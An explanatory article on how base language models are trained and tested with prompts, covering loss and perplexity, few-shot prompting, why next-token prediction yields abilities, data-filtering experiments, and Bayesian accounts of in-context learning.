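# What language models learn from pre-training, and how prompts and text completion are used to test it

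## What is a base model, and what does it mean to test one with a prompt?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a piece of text and assigns a probability to each thing that could come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, mostly web pages, adjusting its weights (the numbers inside the network, often billions of them) to raise the probability it assigns to whatever actually came next. This is pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage of training. A base model is the model before anyone has trained it to chat or follow instructions. Assistants like ChatGPT and Claude began as base models.

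A base model only continues text. Given a suitable beginning, however, it may produce a correct translation or a working computer program, even though nobody set the model either task. People therefore test a base model by writing the beginning of a text, called the prompt, and examining the model's continuation, called the completion.

### Tokens, probabilities and loss

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes the vocabulary of GPT-2, an OpenAI model. The vocabulary starts with the 256 possible bytes (a byte is the unit of storage that holds one unaccented letter). Merging strings that often occur together brings it to 50,257 tokens. A common word usually gets one token, and a rare one gets several. Since any string can be broken down into bytes, the model can assign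 a probability to any text.

At each position the model outputs one probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these add up to 1. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it. Training pushes that product up. In practice developers work with logarithms and averages, and minimise a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

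loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens the model has to predict, and p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability it gave to the token that really came at position t. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model predicts its last three tokens like this:

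| Text so far | Next token | Probability | −ln p | In bits (−log₂ p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 1/8 | 2.08 | 3 |
| I really | like | 1/2 | 0.69 | 1 |
| I really like | chocolate | 1/32 | 3.47 | 5 |

The −ln p column adds up to 6.24, and dividing by three gives a loss of 2.08. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which here comes to 8. This means that, on average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Many authors call the loss "log-perplexity".

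Both numbers depend on how the tokenizer splits the text. If another model's tokenizer splits "chocolate" into two tokens that together get the same probability of 1/32, the total is still 9 bits, but it is spread over four tokens instead of three. Perplexity then falls from 8 to about 4.8, although the model's predictions are no better. When OpenAI proposed perplexity as an industry-wide measure in November 2026, Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which by itself lowers their per-token perplexity.

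Bits per byte avoids this by dividing the total number of bits by the length of the text in bytes. The three words above, including the spaces before them, take up 22 bytes, so both models score 9/22, or about 0.41. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) measured three Qwen3 models on news articles published a year after the models' release, so the models could hardly have memorised them. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, scored 0.80 bits per byte, and the largest, with 14 billion, scored 0.60. The largest scored 1.87 on *Finnegans Wake*, which James Joyce wrote in a largely invented language.

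A falling loss means that the model predicts the test text better. As Raschka points out, this measures prediction and not success at any task. A 5% drop in loss shows that the model has improved at something, but we have to ask it questions to find out whether that is French verbs or the layout of legal notices.

### Where the base model stands in training

Most companies keep the details of their training private, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models were first pre-trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. About three quarters of this was web pages, and the rest was academic PDFs, code, and smaller amounts of mathematics and encyclopedia text. Mid-training followed, using 100 billion tokens of selected material that included a good deal of mathematics, code and question-answer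 text. A third stage, of 50 or 100 billion tokens depending on the model's size, prepared the model for very long documents. All three stages used next-token prediction, and the result was the base model.

Everything after that is post-training. The Olmo team fine-tuned the base model on example responses, then trained it on pairs of better and worse responses. They then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, such as a mathematical result that a program can check. For the larger model with step-by-step reasoning, the whole run took about 56 days, including 47 for the base model.

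Mid-training makes the term "base model" less clear. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked-out reasoning in this stage to prepare the model for post-training. They kept such material out of pre-training, partly because it "tends to have an outsized impact on evaluation results" and would have made it harder to compare other sources of text. A base model of this kind has therefore already been trained on text that looks rather like a test, so its score is weaker evidence about what ordinary web text teaches than the score of a model from 2019 or 2020.

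### One question, three prompts

A base model given only the question "What is the capital of Australia?" may well continue with "What is the capital of New Zealand?" and then a third question of the same sort. It predicts a list of questions because a bare quiz question on the web is often the first line of one. We can't tell from this continuation whether the model could have produced the answer, Canberra.

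If the prompt is changed to "What is the capital of Australia? Answer:", the model is likely to continue with the name of a city and unlikely to continue with another question. But the form of the answer can still vary. The model might write "Canberra", or it might write a paragraph about the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne with the right answer in the middle. A program that checks for an exact match would mark the paragraph wrong.

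The third way is to put two solved examples before the question: "What is the capital of Peru? Answer: Lima. What is the capital of Kenya? Answer: Nairobi. What is the capital of Australia? Answer:". The pattern makes a single city name by far the most natural continuation.

Researchers call the first two prompts zero-shot, because they contain no solved examples, and the last one few-shot. A prompt with exactly one example is one-shot. The model's weights don't change in any of these cases. The model picks up the task from the prompt, which is known as in-context learning, and keeps nothing it picked up once the prompt is gone.

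The model outputs probabilities, so whoever runs it must also choose how to turn them into text. Suppose that after the few-shot prompt the model gives Canberra 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step, so it always produces Canberra. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it produces Sydney about three times in ten. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less likely tokens. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Canberra's probability rises to 0.78 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.47 at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes equivalent to greedy decoding.

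The choice of decoding method depends on the task. Radford and colleagues decoded greedily when they tested GPT-2 on translation, but for summaries they sampled from the two most likely tokens at each step because this reduced repetition. Many tests compare the probabilities that the model assigns to answers written in advance, without generating any text.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Before 2019, the usual way to get a language system to do a task was to collect thousands of labelled examples and train on them. Radford and colleagues suspected that this might be unnecessary. Web text is full of people doing tasks, such as a journalist quoting a French politician and then giving an English translation, and a large enough model might learn to do these tasks simply because doing them improves its predictions. They trained GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, on 40 gigabytes of text from pages that users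 of the forum Reddit had linked to and others had voted up. Then they tested it on tasks it had not been specifically trained to do.

GPT-2's developers tested it with simple prompts. For questions about a document, they gave it the document and the conversation so far, followed by "A:". GPT-2 scored 55, compared with 89 for people, and equalled or beat three of four earlier systems that had trained on more than 127,000 question-answer pairs. For summaries, they put "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read") after the article. GPT-2 barely did better than three random sentences from the article, but its score dropped by 6.4 points without the cue, so the cue helped. For translation, they gave it example pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence". GPT-2 beat several early systems that had learned to translate French into English without translated examples, though it was far behind the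 best system of that kind. The result surprised the developers because they had filtered out pages in other languages and later found only 10 megabytes of French in the training data.

GPT-2 did poorly on factual questions, getting 4.1% right on Natural Questions, a set of real questions with short answers. Radford and colleagues called its abilities without further training "far from use-able" in practice.

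A year later OpenAI had a model more than a hundred times larger. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, on dozens of tasks, and for each task they compared zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts. Few-shot usually meant 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens that the model could take in at once. These are its percentages of correct answers on three sets of factual questions, with no documents to consult:

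| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |

GPT-2's 4.1% should be compared with the 29.9%, since its prompt also contained example questions and answers. The weights are identical across each row. On WebQuestions, the examples nearly tripled the score, but they could hardly have supplied the facts, because they were about other questions. Brown and colleagues suggested that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike most of the model's training data, and that the examples let it adapt.

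In the LAMBADA test, a model has to predict the last word of a passage, but nothing in the text indicates that the word has to be the last one. Most of GPT-2's wrong answers were reasonable continuations of the sentence but didn't end it. Brown and colleagues rewrote the test as fill-in-the-blank with several solved examples, and GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%. With only one example, its accuracy was 72.5%, lower than with none, perhaps because one example isn't enough to make the pattern clear. After GPT-3, few-shot prompting became the standard way to test a base model.

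### Who tests base models now

Most people never use a base model, and some developers don't release theirs. The developers themselves test base models most, since they have to decide what text to train on. A full training run is far too expensive to repeat for every idea, so Ettinger and colleagues trained large numbers of tiny models, with 30 million weights each, on different mixtures of their sources. Models that small answer many test questions no better than chance, so the team measured how many bits per byte each model needed to encode the correct answer. This measure can improve long before a model answers correctly, and the team used it to predict the best mixture. For bigger decisions they used a suite of harder tests, and they set aside four benchmarks to check that they had not merely tuned the model to the others.

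Researchers outside the large companies use base models to find out where progress comes from. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired each year's public training recipe with every year's public text collection, from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on each combination. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, rather than on loss, because the models had trained on different text and any fixed test text would have resembled some of it more than the rest. Over the period, better data made training about 12 times more efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times more efficient. The experiments were tiny by commercial standards.

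Safety evaluators test base models for a different reason. They want an early estimate of how strong a model is likely to become. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that pre-training loss can forecast a model's strength after pre-training and doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its base models on a fixed sample of its own code. Within days, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, analysed the trend in Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, complains that a measure of pre-training alone misses "at least half the picture".

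### Performance and capability

GPT-3 answered 14.4% of WebQuestions with one kind of prompt and 41.5% with another. Both scores measure its performance, which is what a model does on a given test with a given prompt and decoding method. Its capability is what it can do with at least one prompt, within limits on things like the number of attempts and the length of the prompt. The higher score is the better guide to capability, because a low score may only mean that the prompt was bad. An even better prompt might have raised the score further.

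The definition needs limits on both the prompt and the number of attempts. If the prompt could contain the answer, any model would count as able to answer any question, so the prompt may show what kind of task it is but may not do the task. To see why the number of attempts matters, suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1 and a wrong one 0.6. Greedy decoding will produce the wrong answer every time, while ten samples will include the correct one about 65% of the time. Whether the model "can" answer the question therefore depends on whether ten attempts are allowed and whether someone picks out the correct one. Repeated attempts can also succeed by chance, since ten coin flips would include the right answer to a yes-or-no question 99.9% of the time.

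## Why does training on text prediction produce abilities?

A base model learns to add numbers and recall chemical symbols during pre-training, without anyone programming it to do so. At each step, a program runs the model on a batch of text and computes the loss. It then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Repeating this many thousands of times strengthens any arrangement of weights that improves the predictions, whether it captures the fact that "the" often follows "of" or carries out long addition.

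The loss falls quickly at first because the model learns simple patterns that apply to almost every sentence. Some tokens remain hard to predict from these patterns, and the model can give them a high probability only if it works out the fact, sum or inference they depend on.

### A fact, a sum and a murderer

Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The chemical symbol for tungsten is W" and has learned only that most symbols begin like the element's English name. It expects T or Tu and gives W a probability of, say, 1/64, which is a loss of 6 bits. A model whose weights link tungsten to W might give it 15/16, a loss of about 0.1 bits (both probabilities are invented). Training reduces the loss, so it adjusts the weights towards that link each time the symbol appears in a textbook or a parts catalogue. It makes a thousand such adjustments for a fact stated in a thousand documents, but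 only one for a fact stated in a single document, and later training may undo it.

For "347 + 586 =", storing the answer is a poor strategy. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and most of the sums appear in the training text rarely or never. Suppose that each digit is one token. A model that expects some three-digit number, but has no idea which, pays 3.3 bits per digit, or about 10 bits in all. Partial rules reduce this:

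- The last digit of the answer depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. A hundred stored sums, such as 7 + 6 ending in 3, remove 3.3 bits.
- The first digit must be 8 or 9, because 3 + 5 is 8 and there may be a carry. This brings its cost down to about 1 bit, and the total to about 4.3.
- To remove the rest, the model has to deal with the carries. 7 + 6 carries 1, 4 + 8 + 1 gives 3 and carries 1, and 3 + 5 + 1 gives 9, so the answer is 933.

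Each rule lowers the loss by itself. This matters because training moves in small steps and can't leap to a complete procedure.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, popularised the harder example of predicting the last line of a detective story. Suppose a novel with eight suspects ends with "The murderer was" and a name. A model that gives each suspect an equal chance has a loss of 3 bits on the name. A model that has learned the habits of the genre may reduce this by a fraction of a bit by discounting the most obvious suspect. To remove nearly all of the loss, it has to connect clues, such as a remark about a locked greenhouse in chapter two and an alibi in chapter nine. Three bits is a tiny part of the total loss on a novel of 100,000 tokens, so a model can't learn much from the endings of detective stories alone. But keeping track of who was where, and who had a reason to lie, also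 helps to predict dialogue and court reports, where it reduces the loss slightly on many pages.

Training may not find such a computation, even though it would lower the loss. The network may be too small, the examples may be too few, or there may be no path of small improvements leading to it. A shortcut that gives the same predictions would lower the loss by the same amount. For example, if the novel is famous, the training text probably includes a plot summary, and the model can produce the murderer's name without connecting any clues. To find out which computation a model has learned, researchers have to look at its training data and its mistakes.

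### Why prediction and compression are the same task

The bits in these examples are the same bits used to measure file size. Suppose two people have copies of the same model, and one wants to send the other the last three words of "I really like chocolate". In the earlier example the model gave these words probabilities of 1/8, 1/2 and 1/32.

Arithmetic coding starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible next tokens, giving each a share as wide as its probability. The sender keeps the share belonging to "really" and divides it the same way for the next token, repeating this until the text ends. After "chocolate", the remaining interval is 1/8 × 1/2 × 1/32 = 1/512 wide. Specifying a number in an interval that narrow takes about 9 binary digits, the sum of the 3, 1 and 5 bits for the three words. The receiver runs the same model, checks which token's share contains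 the number, and recovers the words one at a time. Without compression, the three words would take up 22 bytes, or 176 bits. Greene puts the method's overhead at a couple of bits, even for long texts.

A compressor is also a predictor, because giving some continuations shorter codes than others amounts to assigning them higher probabilities. The loss in bits, summed over a text, is the size of the compressed file, so reducing one always reduces the other.

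The largest Qwen3 model compressed Greene's 1-megabyte sample of news articles to 0.60 bits per byte, while zstd, a widely used compression program, compressed it to 2.47. This comparison overstates the model's advantage because it leaves out the model's weights, which the receiver also needs. Even the smallest Qwen3 model takes up about 600 megabytes. Greene estimates that the sender would need to compress about 2.9 gigabytes of news before that model and its output together took up less space than zstd's output.

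Greene also describes a way to avoid sending the weights. Sender and receiver start with the same random weights. The sender encodes a batch of text with the current model, the receiver decodes it, and both then train on it in exactly the same way. The total message length is the sum of the losses over training, plus the length of a short program. Memorising a passage doesn't shorten its own encoding, because the sender has already sent it before the model trains on it, so training helps only through what carries over to later text. Ordinary pre-training is similar as long as the text seldom repeats, which is a good reason to expect it to favour learning a method of addition over memorising a list of answers.

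### What the training text has to contain

If training adjusts the weights each time a fact occurs, models should do best on what their training text mentions most. Two studies of older models found this pattern. In one of them, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi and colleagues (2022) tested models whose training text was public, so they could count how often each number occurred in it. On some arithmetic tasks, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of the numbers than for the least frequent tenth. A complete procedure for multiplication would work equally well on 24 and 23, so these models had learned at most part of such a procedure. Some of the gap may have another cause, however, since frequent numbers also tend to be small or round.

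In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2022) tested whether models answer trivia questions more accurately when more training documents mention both the subject of the question and the answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, got about 25% of the questions right when there were around ten such documents, and over 55% when there were around ten thousand. Well-documented facts might simply be easier, so they also trained a smaller model on text with some of the relevant documents deleted, and its accuracy on the affected questions fell. They estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on rarely mentioned facts.

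Reasoning appears to depend on training data differently. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) studied which documents had contributed to particular answers from two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They applied influence functions to a sample of five million pre-training documents. These functions estimate how the probability of an answer would have changed if a given document had counted slightly more in training.

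The most influential documents stated the answer for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For simple mathematical problems, they almost never stated the answer, even when it appeared somewhere in the sample. Instead, they tended to show the method, such as a formula or code for finding the slope of a line through two points. The same documents tended to be influential for other problems of the same type with different numbers, as one would expect if the model had learned a procedure from them.

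Influence functions are approximations, and five million documents are a small part of a pre-training collection. The result also does not necessarily conflict with that of Razeghi and colleagues, because a model can learn a procedure from worked examples and still carry it out less reliably on unfamiliar numbers.

### The pull of probable text

The same reasoning predicts characteristic mistakes. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that researchers should study language models as biologists study animals, by asking what problem shaped them. (Autoregression here means predicting each word from the words before it.) They compared models to Clark's nutcracker, which stores thousands of seeds each year and has a better spatial memory than related birds that depend less on stored food. They reasoned that a model shaped by next-word prediction should do better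 when the task, the input or the correct answer is more probable, even on tasks where probability should make no difference.

McCoy and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models had also gone through post-training, but the researchers expected the much longer pre-training to have influenced them more. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over a hundred times more common on the internet than a shift of 12, though neither is harder to decode. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something that "was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12.

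These are some of GPT-4's scores:

| Task | What varied | Accuracy in the probable case | Accuracy in the improbable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | The correct answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | The correct answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | The variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a sentence with a shift of 13 | The input | 21% | 11% |

The effect of the answer's probability follows from Bayes' rule, under which an answer's probability depends on both how well it fits the input and how likely it was beforehand. Suppose a model's imperfect decoding of a word favours the correct reading over a wrong one by 10 to 1, but the wrong word is 100 times more common in ordinary text. The model will then favour the wrong word by 10 to 1. This is sensible for text on the web, where a strange word is often a typing error, and is a fault only when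 somebody wants the letters decoded exactly.

Training a model to reason at length weakens the effect without removing it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated the tests on o1, an OpenAI model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also used more tokens on the improbable cases, which suggests that they were harder for the model even when it answered correctly. Newer models may decode any shift cipher without trouble, in which case detecting the effect would require a task hard enough to produce some errors.

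A base model's right answer to a problem in a familiar form is therefore weak evidence that it has learned a general procedure. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

### The order in which skills appear

Developers of some open models publish checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training. Researchers can test these in sequence to see when each skill appears. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, using 91 small tasks and models from four families, ranging from 410 million to 13 billion weights. They used about 20 checkpoints per model, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training. They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold,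 such as 80%.

The models first learned to copy text and to work out whom a pronoun refers to in simple cases. They then learned to change letters to capitals, then to change word forms, such as "run" to "running", and then to translate and do other tasks that require knowledge. Arithmetic in several steps was among the last abilities they learned. The order was much the same from model to model, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. The correlation was 0.87 between two models from the same developer, one trained mainly on ordinary language and the other on a mixture with a lot of code, so the order doesn't seem to depend much on the mixture of text.

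Liu and colleagues also built tasks by chaining simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in 3 before both. They take this as evidence that models build complex skills out of simpler ones, but the evidence is rather weak. If two steps each succeed 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the combined task succeeds only about 64% of the time. It would therefore reach any fixed accuracy threshold later than its parts, however the model had learned it.

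Liu and colleagues recorded each model's internal activity just before it answered and used it to compare tasks. They then predicted the learning curve of a combined task from the curves of tasks with similar activity, without testing the combined task itself. The predictions accounted for roughly 70 to 80% of the variation in accuracy over training, which suggests that tasks a model processes in similar ways develop together.

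The shared order holds only with fixed thresholds. When Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned once a model reached a set fraction of its own best score, the agreement between models dropped substantially. They suggest that a weak model can get close to its own low best score early on without being able to do the task usefully.

Changes inside the networks are consistent with this. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared internal features, which are patterns of activity that respond to something specific in the text, at different points in training. Early checkpoints mostly had features for the shapes of words, including one for plural nouns ending in "-ists". Later ones had more features for grammar and meaning, such as one for named entities. We would expect this order if training favors whatever lowers the loss. Word endings occur in every sentence and need little computation,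 so learning them lowers the loss a lot early on. A rule that needs several other skills can't lower the loss until the model has learned those skills.

### Taking the data away

Correlations with frequency don't show whether the data caused the ability. The direct test is to train a model without the relevant text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for knowledge related to biological weapons, which they hoped to keep out of models whose weights anyone can download. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of mid-training data.

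Their filter flagged any document containing at least two technical terms from a list taken from 24,453 biology papers. The strictest version removed every flagged document, which came to 8.4% of pre-training documents and 9.4% of mid-training documents. A milder version passed the flagged mid-training documents to a small classifier, which cleared about half of them. Both versions also removed a good deal of harmless biology.

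O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with a public set of four-option questions about dangerous biology. Always picking the longest option gets 46% of these questions right, compared with 25% by chance, so the team made two stricter tests. The first excluded all questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The second presented no options side by side and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question.

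The filtered models scored at chance level on this last test. They did somewhat better than chance on the ordinary multiple-choice questions, perhaps because they had learned some general tricks for such tests. The filtering caused no noticeable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

Further training gives stronger evidence than a low test score, which may only mean that the knowledge is hard to reach. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering the training data with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on unwanted topics. They then trained both kinds of model a little more on ordinary Wikipedia text. The models with circuit breaking quickly recovered much of their knowledge of dangerous biology, while the filtered models didn't improve. The Wikipedia text could hardly have taught the models this knowledge, so they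 must have still had it after circuit breaking.

They also trained the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models resisted it well for 10,000 steps. Even if they had eventually caught up, this would not have shown that they had the knowledge from the start, because they could have learned it during this training.

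The filtered models lacked facts, but they could still use facts given in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues added a scientific abstract containing the answer, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. The filtered models had kept the ability to read a technical passage and draw a conclusion from it, which a model can learn from any other kind of technical writing.

A filter that misses a small share of the relevant text may leave enough for later training to build on. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) generated all the training text themselves, so they could control exactly how much of each kind it contained. The text consisted of arithmetic word problems set in different surroundings, such as a zoo or a school. One setting was rare in pre-training and appeared only in the simplest problems. They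 then used reinforcement learning on problems from both the common and the rare setting. When the rare setting made up 0.1% of pre-training or less, the models failed to carry their skill over to it. At 1% they succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations. The models had only 100 million weights, so the exact threshold may not apply elsewhere.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried something similar at a much larger scale with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of roughly 3 trillion weights. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data before releasing the weights. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained with the material. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the test gives the model a short hint and both the source code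 and the compiled version of a program with a recently disclosed weakness. The model has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still succeeded 81% of the time. The previous model, Kimi K3, succeeded 33% of the time, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). So about five sixths of the improvement over that model came without the removed material. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested the released model on three simulated computer networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that it did about as well as a leading American model from June, though neither completed the hardest network.

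This case is weak evidence against removing data. According to Maier, Moonshot removed the material from mid-training and reinforcement learning but not from pre-training. The company's Kimi blog describes the model as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", so the model probably inherited whatever K3 had learned about security from the web. The tests also measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked for specific facts, which a model can hardly reconstruct if no document in its training data states them. Writing an attack on a program whose source code is in the prompt mostly takes skill at reading and writing code, and Moonshot deliberately kept the general coding tasks. Even a filter applied from the start of pre-training might therefore leave much of the hacking ability in place, unless it removed so much code that the model became a poor programmer.

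## How does a prompt call up an ability?

Pre-training leaves many abilities in the same weights, and few of them help to predict any particular text. Knowing how to find the slope of a line doesn't help to predict a recipe. Something in the prompt must therefore determine which abilities affect the next token. Researchers disagree about whether a prompt only selects something the model has already learned or can also teach it something new.

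### Working out what kind of text this is

Documents come in different kinds, and recognising the kind makes the rest easier to predict. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued that in-context learning is a by-product of this. During pre-training, a model lowers its loss by using the first few sentences of a document to narrow down what sort of document it is. The examples in a few-shot prompt look like part of a document in which the same thing keeps happening, so the model continues the pattern. In a formula:

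P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | prompt, task) × P(task | prompt)

The sum runs over all the tasks that the text might be an example of. Xie and colleagues illustrate the idea with a prompt that lists famous people and their nationalities and ends with "Marie Curie was". Suppose the text can only be a list of nationalities or an ordinary biography, in which "was" more often leads to "born" or "a physicist". As invented numbers, let the probability before any examples be 0.1 for a list and 0.9 for a biography, and let the correct nationality come next with probability 0.9 in a list and 0.05 in a biography. The probability of "Polish" is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135.

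Adding "Albert Einstein was German" raises the odds of a list from 1:9 to 2:1 by Bayes' rule, because the word "German" is 18 times more probable in a list than in a biography. Adding "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" multiplies the odds by 18 again, to 36:1.

| Examples in the prompt | Probability of a list | Probability of a biography | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
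| Einstein | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Einstein and Gandhi | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.88 |

The examples contain nothing about Curie, so they change only the probabilities of the two tasks. The 0.9 comes from pre-training, and no number of examples can raise the answer's probability above it. This would explain how examples about other questions could nearly triple GPT-3's score on WebQuestions. The formula describes the model's probabilities, but the network doesn't need to contain a list of tasks or apply Bayes' rule to them.

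However, few-shot prompts are unlike ordinary text, which rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so every join between examples is misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that the method can still work for an idealised model that has fitted its training text exactly. For each wrong task, they divided the probability of the prompt under that task by its probability under the right one. If each example carries more information about the task than the joins obscure, this ratio shrinks roughly like e^(−rn), where n is the number of examples and r is a positive number (about 2.9 in the Curie example, the logarithm of 18). The wrong tasks therefore drop out of the sum as n grows. Longer examples carry more information, and both the question and the answer contribute. If two tasks are too similar for the condition to hold, they tend to give similar answers, so confusing them does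 little harm.

To test the theory, they trained small models on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated by five hidden rules. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Extra examples didn't help when all the training text followed a single rule, and in-context learning failed when the prompt followed a rule absent from the training text. The models also departed from the ideal, because reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points even though the order carried no information about the rule.

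The failure on new rules suggests that prompts can only select abilities the model already has, but five rules are very few, and a model trained on more varied text might generalise further. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later work by other researchers in which transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, handled classes of function that were absent from their pre-training data.

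### Recognising a task and learning one

If examples only help a model to recognise a task, it shouldn't matter much whether their answers are right. Min, Lyu and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) by giving the examples random labels, so that a glowing review might be labelled "negative". They used six models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, and scored each in two ways. Most prompts had 16 examples, and all 26 sets of questions were classification or multiple-choice.

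Random labels lowered the score by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, compared with correct labels. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered it more, by 3 to 16 points in most setups, even though the labels still came from the right set. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models chose the most probable label for each input. The examples evidently helped by showing what the inputs looked like and which answers were possible, as the Bayesian account predicts.

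Only two of the six models had more than 7 billion weights, and Min and colleagues tried those two on just six sets of questions. Random labels are also a weak test of whether a model can learn from the pairing, because about half of them are correct when there are only two possible answers. Consistently reversed labels are a better test, since a model that follows them should score well below 50%.

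Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran this test with 16 examples per class. GPT-3's accuracy fell to chance but no lower. Google's PaLM base models, the largest with 540 billion weights, fell as low as 31%. Text-davinci-002 fell lower still, from 90.3% to 22.5%, but it had gone through post-training. Post-training doesn't always have this effect, since versions of PaLM fine-tuned on instructions never fell below chance. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tested two other families, LLaMA and Falcon, and found that reversed labels usually made their predictions significantly worse.

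Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, measured task recognition and task learning separately. They used random labels to measure task recognition. To measure task learning, they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, reassigned them for every prompt, and removed any description of the task. A model could then learn that 1 meant "positive" only from the examples.

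They tested three families of models on 16 classification datasets. With eight randomly labelled examples, even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, beat guessing by about 10 points, but larger models and more examples barely raised accuracy. When arbitrary symbols replaced the labels, accuracy rose with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with these symbols as with ordinary, correct labels. Model size helped less for judging whether one sentence follows from another, which is harder than judging sentiment.

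The Bayesian account can accommodate these results if it includes "sentiment with the labels reversed" as a candidate task with a very low starting probability. Suppose the odds against this task are a million to one, and a large model judges reviews well enough that each reversed label is nine times more probable under the reversed task than under the ordinary one. Seven such examples outweigh those odds. If a smaller model's judgements are so uncertain that each label is only 1.5 times more probable, it needs 35 examples. Random labels favor each task about equally often, so the ordinary task remains more probable. This would explain why larger models follow reversed labels more readily, even though they have presumably learned the usual meaning of "positive" more thoroughly.

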